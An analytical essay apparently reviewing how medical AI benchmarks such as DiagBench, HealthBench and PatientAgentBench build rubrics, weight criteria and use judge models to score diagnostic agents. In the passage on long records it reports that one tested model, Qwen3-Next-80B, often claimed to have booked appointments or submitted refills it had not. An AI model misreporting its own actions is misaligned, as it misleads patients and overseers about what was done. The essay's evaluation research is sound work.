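HealthBench uses far more physicians than DiagBench. They practise in 60 countries, and each conversation has its own rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and seeking missing context, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Each conversation has about ten criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. Some criteria subtract points for harmful content, so a physician can describe a dangerous statement directly.

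HealthBench's criteria were easier to write in one respect, because every model replies to the same conversation. In DiagBench, each agent's choices determine which results it sees. A physician who writes "after the wound culture grows *Staphylococcus aureus*" has to allow for agents that never order the culture, or for a simulator that returns a different organism. Criteria for trajectories therefore need a rule for conditions that never arise.

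OpenAI's follow-up, *HealthBench Professional*, covers questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians write and repeatedly adjudicate each example's rubric over three phases, whereas one reviewer makes a single pass in DiagBench. Repeated adjudication should remove more of the disputed criteria. OpenAI chose examples partly because they were difficult for its own current models, so they aren't a random sample of what clinicians ask. Like HealthBench, *HealthBench Professional* grades chat answers rather than a sequence of tests.

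Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, cover the part of the work-up that DiagBench leaves out. Their agents interview a simulated patient for up to 12 turns, and the criteria are "must-ask" questions that a competent clinician would put to that patient. These fall into six categories:

- the main symptom: when it started, where it is and what makes it worse
- warning signs, such as chest pain that spreads to the arm or jaw
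- questions that separate the likely diagnoses from the dangerous ones
- medical history, medicines and allergies
- work, travel, contacts and other exposures
- effects on daily life, and what worries the patient most

A language model, rather than a physician, first drafts the criteria as questions based on clinical guidelines. A second model scores the questions, and another checks that they cover the warning signs that the guidelines require. Rejected drafts go back for revision. Three experts then vote independently to keep or delete each remaining question and suggest changes to its wording. The team keeps a question if at least two experts vote for it, then merges questions that overlap. The result is more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients.

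Voting is quick, but it works better for deleting bad questions than for finding missing ones. If the models never propose a question about recent surgery, the experts can't vote for one. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a model drafts criteria from the consultation and the original doctor's reply, and physicians then report missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked dangers. The draft is revised and reviewed again until they have no more corrections. This procedure can recover a missing criterion, though physicians who start from a draft may still think mainly about what is already in it.

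The agents are weak at covering the must-ask questions. The best of four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered only about 52% of them, and Qwen3 stayed at around 30 to 35% however long the interview lasted. Gong and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, which stated what it would be evaluated on, so the low scores can't be explained by a failure to tell the agents that history taking mattered.

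| Benchmark | What the criteria grade | Who writes and reviews them | Average criteria per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagBench | A series of tests and a diagnosis | Two physicians write, a third reviews | 8 |
| HealthBench | One reply in a conversation | Physicians | 10 |
| MedDialogRubrics | Questions in an interview | Models draft, three experts vote | 12 |
| *ClinConsensus* | One written answer | Experts | 30 |
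| *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* | One written answer | One clinician writes, a second reviews | 37 |

DiagBench's rubrics are the shortest in the table, even though a trajectory contains more to grade than a single answer. Eight criteria can't cover every important choice in a work-up of five or six tests, particularly when one is reserved for the final diagnosis. ClinConsensus, by contrast, uses exactly 30 criteria for every case, which makes scores easier to compare but may lead rubric writers to add trivial points to simple cases.

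### One rubric per case, or one for all

Writing new criteria for each patient is slow, so some teams avoid it. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation, grouped under six headings that include clinical safety, the urgency of care and the accuracy of the agent's actions. Clinicians helped develop the rules behind the safety and urgency criteria, but they don't have to annotate new cases. The team argues that a benchmark is harder to cheat on when there is no answer key per case for a model to memorise.

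*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) uses an even more general scale, which scores a model's chain of reasoning for coherence, support from evidence, hallucination (invented facts), completeness and traceability. In this paper, "trajectory" means the reasoning behind an answer to a medical question rather than a series of tests with results.

Medical educators have used general scales for years. With one of these, Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), raters grade the reasoning in a doctor's admission note under four headings: the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one and the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues report that R-IDEA raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the original IDEA scale, the figure was only 0.53 to 0.64. So raters can apply a well-designed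 general scale consistently. But these figures come from notes written by people, and Jiang and colleagues say that R-IDEA's reliability for language models has yet to be established.

Researchers already use both approaches to evaluate AI. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collects 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies of written clinical answers. Some of those studies used R-IDEA or the Bond score, a general scale for rating the quality of a list of possible diagnoses. Another study, on treatment and management decisions, used a separate rubric for each question.

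General scales and case-specific criteria differ mainly in who supplies the clinical knowledge. To mark Agent A down for completeness on a general scale, the grader has to know that a bleeding patient needs matched blood. The criterion "the agent orders blood typing" already contains that knowledge, so a grader with little medical training could apply it. This is a strong reason to prefer case-specific criteria when a language model does the grading. But like an OSCE checklist, they cover only what the author foresaw. If an agent ordered a drug the patient was allergic to, a general criterion on medication safety would catch it, but a rubric for an ectopic pregnancy case probably wouldn't.

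General and case-specific criteria can be combined with little extra work. ResidencyRL grades general clinical skills with fixed instructions and adds a case-specific rubric. The evaluation of live consultations also uses both, with a general form adapted from an examination for human doctors. DiagBench would need to add only a short list of general safety criteria.

### Testing a rubric before using it

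Even a carefully written rubric can rank a bad answer above a good one. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, devised a test that catches some of these failures. They designed it for clinical notes, not diagnostic trajectories. The notes come from Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of consultations into entries in the patient's chart and is made by the team's company, Canvas Medical.

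A clinician reads the transcript and the patient's history, then compares three to five notes that different versions of Hyperscribe produced for the same visit. The clinician picks the best and the worst notes before writing weighted criteria, from scratch or by editing a starter list. Every rubric must include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the chart already contains. A second clinician independently does the same for that case.

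A language model then scores the best and the worst note against the new rubric, three times each. The team accepts the rubric only if

max S(worst note) < min S(best note)

where S is the score out of 100, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the three runs. Suppose the preferred note scores 78, 80 and 85, and the rejected one scores 55, 60 and 79. The averages are 81 and 65, which looks like a clear win, but the rubric fails because 79 is higher than 78.

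The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed. Almost half therefore failed to reproduce their own author's preference reliably. The team used 1,646 of those that passed, two for each of its 823 cases. Yet in a survey for the companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians gave a median of 4 out of 5 for confidence that their rubrics captured what "correct" should mean, so an author's confidence evidently can't replace testing. The clinicians also described several kinds of clinical reasoning that they found hard to turn into criteria.

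Some failures may not have been the author's fault. The test checks the rubric and the scoring model together, so a good rubric can fail because the model applies it incorrectly. A rubric may also have failed because the best and worst notes were nearly the same.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a rubric unrelated to quality would still put the better note first up to half the time by chance. Among the accepted rubrics, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%, which suggests that most did much better than chance. But the team had already discarded the rubrics that put the notes in the wrong order, so the gap partly reflects that selection.

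The clinicians wrote their criteria after seeing particular notes, so they may have concentrated on the faults in those notes. With later versions of Hyperscribe, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores reached 100%. The scores don't show whether the notes had become very good or had new faults that nobody had written criteria for.

Qiu and colleagues report no comparable test for DiagBench. To adapt it, a physician would read several agents' trajectories for each case and choose the best and the worst, and the team would compare those choices with the rubric's scores. Trajectories would be harder to compare than notes, because an agent can choose good tests but run them in a bad order. But the comparison would show whether DiagBench's 399 rubrics give higher scores to the trajectories physicians prefer.

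### Criteria written with the answer in view

In DiagBench, physicians read the whole reference path before writing any criteria, so they may have turned the path itself into a list of criteria. The rubric score would then be little more than recall with some attention to order, and it would have the same bias towards one route. MedRealMM adopted rubrics because several different replies can be appropriate in the same consultation, and a rubric that restates one doctor's choices loses the advantage of accepting the others.

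The infected leg case gives the objection some support. Four of its nine criteria follow one sequence: a blood count, a wound culture once the neutrophils are raised, blood cultures once the wound grows *Staphylococcus aureus*, and a diagnosis once the blood cultures are negative. An agent might sensibly culture a discharging wound without waiting for a blood count, but it could miss out on 8 points if the second of these criteria is read literally.

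In the ectopic pregnancy case, by contrast, the criteria on fluids, transfusion and the surgical team must have come from the physicians' own knowledge, because reference paths contain only tests and a diagnosis. The same is probably true of two criteria in the leg case, on deep vein thrombosis and antibiotic resistance. DiagAgent failed all of these criteria. Two cases prove little, but an agent rewarded in training for matching the path would be expected to fail criteria that go beyond it. If many of the 3,318 criteria restate the path, they favour DiagAgent over the general models.

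DeepSeek-v3 helped write the path, so some criteria may reflect that model's reasoning about what is important. DeepSeek-v3 is also one of the systems that the benchmark ranks.

A writer who can't see the path at all doesn't know what the tests showed, so they can't write criteria about how to respond to the results and may ask for tests that make no sense for this patient. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which evaluates decisions about hospital inpatients, tries a compromise in which a language model is given the patient's later course when it writes the rubric but is instructed never to mention it in a criterion. This keeps out criteria that openly depend on the future, but it can't remove the influence of hindsight, because a writer who knows that a blood culture came back positive is more likely to ask for one.

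A stricter method would show physicians the case in stages and have them write criteria for each decision before they see the next result. This would take longer, but it would put them in the agent's position. A quicker safeguard would be to show the third physician in DiagBench's procedure only the opening account and ask which criteria a doctor could reasonably be expected to meet with that information. Qiu and colleagues could also count how many of the existing criteria only name a test on the path, which would show how serious the problem is without requiring new criteria.

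## How weights turn verdicts into a score

Once the judge model has marked every criterion in a case as met or not met, DiagBench uses the fourth physician's weights to turn those verdicts into a score. The weights range from 0 for an uninformative criterion to 10 for an essential, "non-negotiable" one. According to Qiu and colleagues, the physician gave high weights to steps such as ordering the right test or narrowing the diagnosis, and low weights to minor ones, such as scheduling a follow-up for no clear reason.

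The score for one case is the share of the available points that the agent earned:

case score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weighted rubric score is the mean of the case scores:

weighted rubric score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is the agent's score in case i and n is the number of cases.

The weights raise DiagAgent's score in the case of the man with the infected leg. The nine criteria for this case are worth 54 points in total. DiagAgent missed two of them, on antibiotic resistance (3 points) and on ruling out a clot in the leg (2 points), so it earned 49 of 54 points, or 91%. If every criterion counted equally, its score would be seven out of nine, or 78%.

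The nine weights are the whole numbers from 10 down to 2, each used once, so the physician seems to have ranked the criteria rather than judged each one separately. Some criterion has to come last in a ranking, and here it was the one about the clot, even though a clot can kill if it travels to the lungs. If that criterion had a weight of 10 instead of 2, DiagAgent's score would fall to 79%.

### Two agents that meet the same number of criteria

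Suppose the physicians wrote six criteria for the invented patient with the ruptured ectopic pregnancy. None of them covers the diagnosis, which keeps the arithmetic short. Agent A ordered a pregnancy test, an ultrasound and a CT scan. A second invented agent, Agent B, immediately recommended fluids and blood and asked for a surgeon. It then ordered only a CT scan, saw blood in the abdomen and correctly diagnosed a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

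| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a pregnancy test before any other test | 9 | Met | Not met |
| Orders a pelvic ultrasound next | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends resuscitation with fluids and blood | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Asks for a surgeon | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Orders blood typing | 7 | Not met | Not met |
| Does not delay surgery with a CT scan | 6 | Not met | Not met |
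| Points earned | 50 available | 17 (34%) | 20 (40%) |

Each agent meets two of the six criteria, so a simple count would tie them at 33%. The weights put Agent B ahead because the physicians consider fluids and a surgeon more important than the tests that confirm the diagnosis. F1 instead puts Agent A ahead, with a score of 0.57. Agent B's F1 is 0 because its only test is not on the reference path.

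### Whether good steps can make up for a dangerous omission

DiagBench's formula lets an agent make up for any omission with points earned elsewhere. An agent that met every criterion except resuscitation would score 40 out of 50, or 80%, even though resuscitation's weight of 10 is supposed to mean it is non-negotiable. An agent that ordered all the right tests but missed both resuscitation and the surgeon would still score 60%, well above Agent B, even though the patient might bleed to death.

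The result was similar for DiagBench's real patient with this condition. DiagAgent earned 31 points from four criteria on the diagnosis, imaging, alternative diagnoses and reasons for each test. It earned none of the 10 points for the resuscitation plan or the 9 points for treating the shock caused by the bleeding.

HealthBench, which grades single chat replies, lets physicians subtract points for errors and unsafe advice. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapt 79 of its consultations to the Japanese health system and keep its scoring rule:

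case score = sum of the points of all criteria met, positive and negative / sum of the positive points

Under this rule, the physicians in the invented case would turn the last criterion into a 6-point penalty for delaying surgery with a CT scan. That would leave 44 positive points. Agent A would have 17 − 6 = 11 points, so its score would fall from 34% to 25%. Agent B would have 14 points, or 32%.

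The penalty looks harsher than it is. When a positive criterion becomes a penalty of the same size, every agent's score in that case changes by the same formula:

new score = (50 × old score − 6) / 44

The agents therefore stay in the same order within the case. Negative points also let good steps compensate for bad ones, since Agent A can still make up for the CT scan by earning 6 points elsewhere.

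Negative points prevent an agent from earning credit by doing nothing. Under DiagBench's rule, an agent that stops without ordering or recommending anything gets 6 points out of 50 because it has not delayed surgery with a CT scan. With negative points, it would get 0.

Negative points can also bring a case score below zero. An agent that ordered only a CT scan would have −6 points out of 44, or −14%. HealthBench limits the final mean to between 0 and 1 but does not limit individual case scores, so a harmful answer in one case can cancel points from another. If the same agent scored 50% on a second patient, its mean would be 18%, compared with 25% if the negative score were first raised to zero.

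A badly worded penalty can also take points away from a correct answer. In one consultation about a cough syrup, the original criterion would have penalised an accurate statement about a Japanese product's ingredients if the product's name had simply been inserted, because the Japanese formula differs from the original. Hisada and colleagues' physician-reviewed criteria reduced false penalties by 7.1 percentage points compared with a plain machine translation, on the negative criteria they had adapted to Japan.

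Under a must-pass rule, an agent cannot make up for failing a required criterion by doing well on others. If resuscitation is a must-pass criterion, Agent A fails the case no matter how well it chose its tests, while Agent B passes and keeps its 40%.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | An agent that stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion counts equally | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| DiagBench's weights | 34% | 40% | 12% |
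| Negative points for the CT scan | 25% | 32% | 0% |
| DiagBench's weights, with resuscitation as a must-pass | Fail | 40% | Fail |

The must-pass rule fits this patient best, because no test result can make up for leaving her untreated. It would fit the man with the infected leg less well. His physicians gave 9 points to an early blood count, but an agent that cultured the wound first would probably not harm him.

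Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, suggest reporting a safety failure next to the score instead of setting the score to zero. Before looking at any answers, the case writers list which actions or omissions would be dangerous and which alternatives are acceptable. A grader then flags any answer that makes one of those errors, and a high overall score cannot remove the flag. The score still reflects Agent A's two good test choices, which a zero would hide. A stricter approach rates the whole decision by its most harmful element.

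In the same proposal, an AI system that fails to ask for something essential can get at most 2 out of 5 for information seeking, however many other useful questions it asks. Jiang and colleagues say they have no empirical basis for this particular limit and that it needs testing.

Must-pass rules would be awkward to add to DiagBench as it stands. Many agents might fail on resuscitation because nobody asked them about treatment. A must-pass rule also makes the result of a whole case depend on one verdict, so a single mistake by the judge model could fail a good agent or pass a dangerous one.

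### Averaging by case and pooling points

DiagBench calculates a percentage for each case and then averages the percentages, so every patient counts equally. The alternative is to pool the cases, dividing the total points an agent earned by the total available. Suppose Agent A also sees an outpatient whose rubric has only 20 points, and earns 18 of them. Its two case scores are 34% and 90%, and their mean is 62%. Pooling would give it 35 points out of 70, or 50%.

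Pooling gives more influence to patients with long rubrics. DiagBench's published case reports make up a quarter of the cases with rubrics but have about a third of the criteria, so they would probably have disproportionate influence on a pooled score. Averaging by case avoids this, but it makes each point in a short rubric worth more. In the example, one point for the outpatient affects the mean two and a half times as much as one point for the bleeding woman.

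Medical schools have also had to choose how to combine scores. *Development of an Objective Structured Clinical Examination for Assessment of Clinical Skills* describes an emergency medicine exam with 29 to 37 checklist items per station. The school averages the stations' percentage scores so that every station counts equally, however many items it has.

Averaging by case also cancels out a physician's tendency to give high or low weights overall. If one physician gives every criterion in a case twice the weight that a colleague would, the case score stays the same. Differences in how widely physicians spread their weights still affect the score. Weights of 8, 9 and 10 make three criteria count almost equally, whereas weights of 2, 6 and 10 make the last count five times as much as the first.

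A mean can also hide bad results for individual patients, because a high score on one case can offset a very low score on another. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, note that some medical schools require students to pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach the overall pass mark. A benchmark could similarly report the number of patients for whom an agent scored below some minimum.

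On DiagBench's hospital cases, the largest version of DiagAgent has a weighted rubric score of 32.9%. On the cases from the other three sources, it scores 50.3%, compared with 39.1% for Claude-4-Sonnet. Qiu and colleagues attribute the modest scores to the criteria on treatment. That may be part of the reason, but they don't report a score without those criteria, so it's unclear how much the criteria lower the scores.

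DiagAgent's first place is more certain than the size of its lead, because the reported figures don't agree. On the three sources outside the hospital, the paper reports leads of 10.65, 18.62 and 19.98 points over the second-placed system. Each source has 100 cases with rubrics, so averaging by case should put DiagAgent at least 16 points ahead of every rival across the three, but the reported lead over Claude is 11.2 points. For the hospital cases, the paper gives a lead of 7.1 points over the runner-up in one place and more than 8 in another.

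### The same weights for every patient

In DiagBench, a physician sets the weights for each case separately. Jiang and colleagues instead propose rating seven broad areas of an answer, called domains, from 1 to 5 and combining the ratings with fixed weights. They offer three sets of weights, and evaluators choose the one that suits the type of task. One type, the "longitudinal" task, involves reading a patient's records over time.

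| Domain | Diagnostic tasks | Longitudinal tasks | Communication and safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Reasoning process | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Reasoning about time | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Safety | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Communication | 5% | 5% | 15% |

Fixed weights save work and show in advance what the evaluators value, but they can't reflect how urgent a particular case is. In the diagnostic set, safety counts for 10%, so an answer that scores 1 for safety and 5 in every other domain still averages 4.6 out of 5. In the invented case, by contrast, the criteria on resuscitation, the surgeon and the CT scan account for 26 of the 50 points.

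Jiang and colleagues treat the combined score as optional and rely on the separate safety flag to catch dangerous answers. They call the weights illustrative and have not validated them. They ask evaluators to choose a set of weights before seeing any results and to publish the unweighted domain scores as well. Evaluators could otherwise easily choose weights that favour one system.

### How much the weights matter

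Homer and colleagues summarise earlier studies of human exams that found weighting made little difference to an exam's quality or its overall pass rate. One would expect this if students who do well on the important items also tend to do well on the others. Several of those studies concluded that examiners should spend their time on something else.

Homer and colleagues argue that a stable pass rate can hide changes for individual students. They rescored a final-year OSCE with 13 stations, using a simpler scheme that gave every item the same maximum, and recalculated the pass mark.

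Weighting changed the result for eight students, or 3%. Five went from pass to fail, and three from fail to pass. The team describes this as about 30% of borderline students, but it gets that figure by assuming that one tenth of the year was borderline and that all eight students were in that group. Reliability, a measure of how reproducible the scores are, was almost the same with weights (0.69) as without (0.68). The weighted scores matched the examiners' overall impressions slightly better.

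The simple scheme also removed partial credit. An item that had been worth 0, 2 or 4 points became worth 0, 0 or 1, so a student who did it adequately but not well now got nothing. Some of the eight changes may come from the loss of partial credit instead of from the weights.

Mihevc compared two sets of weights for a Slovenian exam, one chosen by board members using their judgement and one calculated by the researchers from how long each item took and how difficult it was. Scores using the calculated weights had a correlation of 0.62 with the examiners' overall ratings, compared with 0.50 for the board's weights. So expert judgement doesn't necessarily produce the weights that best match experts' overall ratings. Difficulty is a questionable basis for weighting an AI agent's steps, though, because an easy step, such as recommending fluids for a bleeding patient, can be vital.

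These studies concern students, whereas a benchmark usually ranks systems without setting a pass mark, so the closest equivalent to a borderline student is a pair of systems with nearly equal scores. Many chance effects of the weights should average out over 399 cases, so DiagBench's overall ranking is probably less sensitive to the weights than the score for any one patient.

The effects of the weights will not average out if a system consistently misses the most heavily weighted criteria. Hisada and colleagues cite a study of 184 weighted clinical criteria in which models most often failed those with the highest weights. In that case, weighting would lower every model's score, and it would change the ranking if some models did much worse on those criteria than others. DiagAgent is probably one of the models that would do much worse, given what it missed in the real ectopic pregnancy case.

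It is easy to check how much the ranking depends on the weights, because changing them requires no new verdicts. Qiu and colleagues could recalculate every system's score with equal weights, and then again with each weight randomly changed by a point or two. If DiagAgent stayed in first place every time, the choice of weights would matter little for their main conclusion.

### One physician's weights

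In DiagBench, one physician sets each criterion's weight, so nobody can tell whether a weight of 7 is a common view or one person's opinion. Small differences in the weights can change which agent leads. If another physician gave the invented case's pregnancy test criterion 10 points instead of 9, the ultrasound criterion 9 instead of 8, and the surgeon criterion 8 instead of 10, the total would still be 50, but Agent A would now lead by 38% to 36%.

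Other fields involve more people in setting weights. For *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports*, members of several focus groups allocated points to the items in a Delphi process, a structured method with rounds of feedback. The research team then discussed the results until it agreed on the weights. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* describes a veterinary exam whose staff rate each item's importance from 1 (less important) to 3 (very important), first individually and then as a group.

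The separate ratings are useful for a benchmark because they show how far apart the raters were before any discussion, which a consensus alone would hide. If a second physician weighted even 50 of DiagBench's 399 cases without seeing the first physician's weights, the team could measure how closely the two agreed and how often using one set of weights instead of the other changed which of two agents scored higher.

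## How a judge model decides whether a criterion is met

GPT-4o, DiagBench's judge, decides whether the agent has met each criterion. For example, one criterion in the case of the man with the infected leg is worth 4 points and requires the agent to interpret the laboratory results correctly, which includes recognising a raised neutrophil percentage without mistaking it for a sign of infection throughout the body.

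Qiu and colleagues send GPT-4o a separate request for each criterion, containing the agent's exchange with the simulator and the criterion's text. The request leaves out the true diagnosis, the reference path, the criterion's weight and the case's other criteria. GPT-4o has to decide whether the agent's "recommendations throughout the messages" satisfy the criterion, and reply with only "Yes" or "No". The team gives it no worked examples because they consider the task straightforward.

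A program that converts a judge model's "Yes" or "No" into points also needs a rule for other replies, such as refusals. The DiagBench paper doesn't state one. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) want every report on a judge model to include such a rule, the full prompt and the exact model version.

GPT-4o marked the neutrophil criterion "Yes", which looks like a mistake. DiagAgent had called a normal neutrophil count elevated, yet it earned 4 points for interpreting results correctly. GPT-4o may have accepted the agent's description without checking it against the normal range printed beside the count.

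A verdict in the ectopic pregnancy case is also doubtful. One criterion, worth 6 points, requires the agent to explain why each test is necessary and how it will change immediate decisions about treatment. DiagAgent gave a reason for each of its four tests. The blood count, for example, was to look for anaemia and a raised white cell count. None of the reasons mentions treatment, but the judge again answered "Yes". The two printed cases illustrate the kind of error to look for, but they are too few to establish how common such errors are.

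GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is also outdated as a judge, and more recent benchmarks use much newer models. A newer model might well identify the neutrophil count as normal. Replacing the judge would require rejudging all the old trajectories, since scores from different judges aren't comparable.

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI systems that write clinical notes, in which a judge reviewed a list of possible errors. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

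### One criterion at a time, or the whole answer

Judging each criterion in a separate request keeps one verdict from influencing another. If GPT-4o marked all nine criteria for the infected leg in one reply, favorable verdicts on the first few could make favorable verdicts on the rest more likely. But with separate requests, the judge has to read the same trajectory about eight times per case. Qiu and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

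*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison between judging each criterion separately and rating the whole answer at once. The benchmark grades single written answers to medical questions, so it involves no sequence of tests. Its cases come from online communities where verified physicians reply to questions. A small language model turned each physician's reply into criteria, and GPT-4.1 marked each criterion as met or not met. A judge model also gave each answer an overall rating.

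Two physicians then assessed answers to 50 of the cases, which had 292 criteria in total. The criterion-by-criterion scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for the overall ratings. The overall judge tended to score high and missed serious errors, such as overlooked contraindications, for which the criterion-based grader gave zero.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. With 50 cases, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50, so they overlap. The physicians also assessed the answers against the same criteria, so their scores were probably rubric scores too. In that case, the overall judge had to match a total calculated from criteria it had never seen. The result does support the more modest conclusion that the judge should be given written criteria when physicians have already decided what counts in a case.

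### Yes or no, or a score from 1 to 5

*PatientAgentBench* tests AI assistants that talk to a simulated patient and can book appointments or request prescriptions, rather than diagnostic agents. Its judges score each conversation from 1 to 5 on six broad dimensions instead of giving a verdict on every criterion. The levels are cumulative, so a 4 requires everything that a 3 does. Certain errors, such as failing to give a crisis line to a suicidal patient, force a score of 1 however good the rest of the conversation was.

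Unlike a yes-or-no judgment, a graded score can distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one. But the judge has to weigh many criteria against each other to assign the score, and a reader can't tell from a score of 3 which criteria the assistant missed.

Yes-or-no verdicts can also be too lenient when the question is broad. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which judge models agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the same judges could only pass or fail an answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. A narrow criterion such as "Did the agent order blood typing?" requires much less judgement than "Is this answer safe?", so losing the middle grades should matter less.

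Any scheme also needs a way to handle criteria that don't apply. *PatientAgentBench* gives a default score of 4 to a dimension that a conversation barely tests. The team wanted to compare assistants on every dimension, and it reserved 5 for assistants that found and acted on something subtle. Oddly, an assistant that handles a real clinical problem adequately gets a 3, which is less than it would get if there were no problem to handle. The judge must also distinguish a conversation with nothing to assess from one in which the assistant failed to ask relevant questions.

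DiagBench's judge can't answer "does not apply", and this can change the score. Two of the infected leg criteria depend on raised neutrophils: the one on interpreting the results, and an 8-point one on ordering a wound culture in response. The judge counted both as met, and DiagAgent scored 91%. The score would be 69% if both counted as not met, and 88% if the team left both out of the total. Adding a "does not apply" option would at least let readers see when this happens.

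### Explanations and panels

If a judge model answers only "Yes", a reviewer can't check its reasoning. The judges in *PatientAgentBench* give a short explanation with each score, which the team used to find out why assistants failed. Explanations can also show when a judge has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of answers written for patients in which a judge model and clinicians sometimes agreed that an answer was incomplete, but rarely named the same omission.

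A stricter method would require the judge to quote the trajectory for every part of the criterion before giving its verdict. A program could then check that the quoted words appear in the trajectory. In the ectopic pregnancy case, GPT-4o would have had to quote a sentence in which DiagAgent explained how a test would change the treatment, and there isn't one. Quotations work less well for criteria about what the agent should avoid, because an agent that complied leaves nothing to quote.

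Using several judges can reduce the effect of one model's quirks. *PatientAgentBench* averages the scores of two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team also tried larger panels, but the weaker models it added agreed poorly with clinicians and made the panel less accurate. In the paediatric evaluation, panels did no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Voting can't correct errors that the judges share. A panel of two that gives yes-or-no verdicts would also need a tiebreaker.

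*PatientAgentBench*'s two judges are among the ten models it ranks, and they came first and second. The team hid the models' names from the judges, but a judge may still give higher scores to a style like its own. Both are strong models, so their rankings may also be accurate.

DiagBench has the same overlap, because GPT-4o is one of the systems it grades. On the outpatient notes from MTSamples, GPT-4o had the second-highest rubric score after DiagAgent, although ten of the other thirteen systems diagnosed those patients more accurately. The judge may have favored GPT-4o, but many of the gaps in accuracy are small, only 100 of the 379 cases have rubrics, and GPT-4o's explanations may have been better than its diagnoses. A judge from another company could settle the question by marking the same trajectories.

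### Timing and omissions in a long record

A trajectory is harder to judge than a single answer partly because it contains more to check. One blood count can return a dozen values. *PatientAgentBench*'s conversations run to as many as 15 turns, with requests to the booking and prescription tools in between. Its judges see those requests and their results as well as the conversation. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had done neither, which a judge could not have detected from the conversation alone.

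Criteria about timing require the judge to find two events and compare their positions. Suppose a criterion requires the agent to ask for a surgeon before ordering any scan. An agent that orders three scans and mentions a surgeon in its last message fails the criterion, but its recommendations "throughout the messages" do include a surgeon. DiagBench's prompt gives no instructions about order, so a correct verdict depends on how closely the judge reads the criterion. Numbering the turns and asking the judge to name the turn in which each event occurs would make mistakes easier to spot.

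Omissions are even harder to detect because there is no passage for the judge to find. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs on clinical notes. The judges detected added or altered facts well, but were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness made little difference. Performance partly recovered when the judge checked the note for each fact from the consultation, one by one.

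That last finding favours rubrics, because a criterion such as "the agent orders blood typing" tells the judge exactly which item to look for.

### Hindsight

A judge model reads a trajectory after it has ended, so the outcome can bias how it scores the early steps. In the invented case of the woman with the ruptured ectopic pregnancy, an agent might first propose appendicitis and order a pregnancy test as a precaution. That is a reasonable start for a young woman with abdominal pain, but a judge that has read the whole case might still mark the agent down for not naming the ectopic pregnancy at once. The bias can also favor an agent. Agent B diagnosed the condition from a CT scan without ever testing for pregnancy, and a judge might rate that guess as sounder because it was correct.

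Withholding the true diagnosis, as DiagBench does, only partly prevents this, because GPT-4o still receives the whole trajectory, including every later result and the agent's own final diagnosis. Giving a judge the diagnosis can still be useful, because it can reveal a danger that nobody noticed at the time.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the judge the diagnosis but hide the later evidence. They replay 300 cases (192 real hospital admissions and 108 teaching cases) as a series of decision points. At each one, the AI system sees only the information clinicians could have had by then and decides what to do. If the record doesn't make clear when a result arrived, the team releases it on the latest plausible day, so an error in the timeline should withhold information from the system rather than leak it early.

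The judge, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, assesses each decision separately. Its prompt has three parts. The first contains general scoring instructions. The second, a guide based on a rubric written by cardiologists or surgeons, describes the main risks of the patient's disease and the likely consequences of errors. The third contains the patient's profile, the evidence released so far and the decision. The prompt omits the name of the system that made the decision, any later results and what the patient's clinicians did next.

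Because the judge still knows the diagnosis, the prompt adds four rules against hindsight:

- Judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it.
- Accept any alternative that is clinically defensible.
- Do not penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if the decision could credibly hurt this patient, and not merely because it conflicts with the diagnosis.

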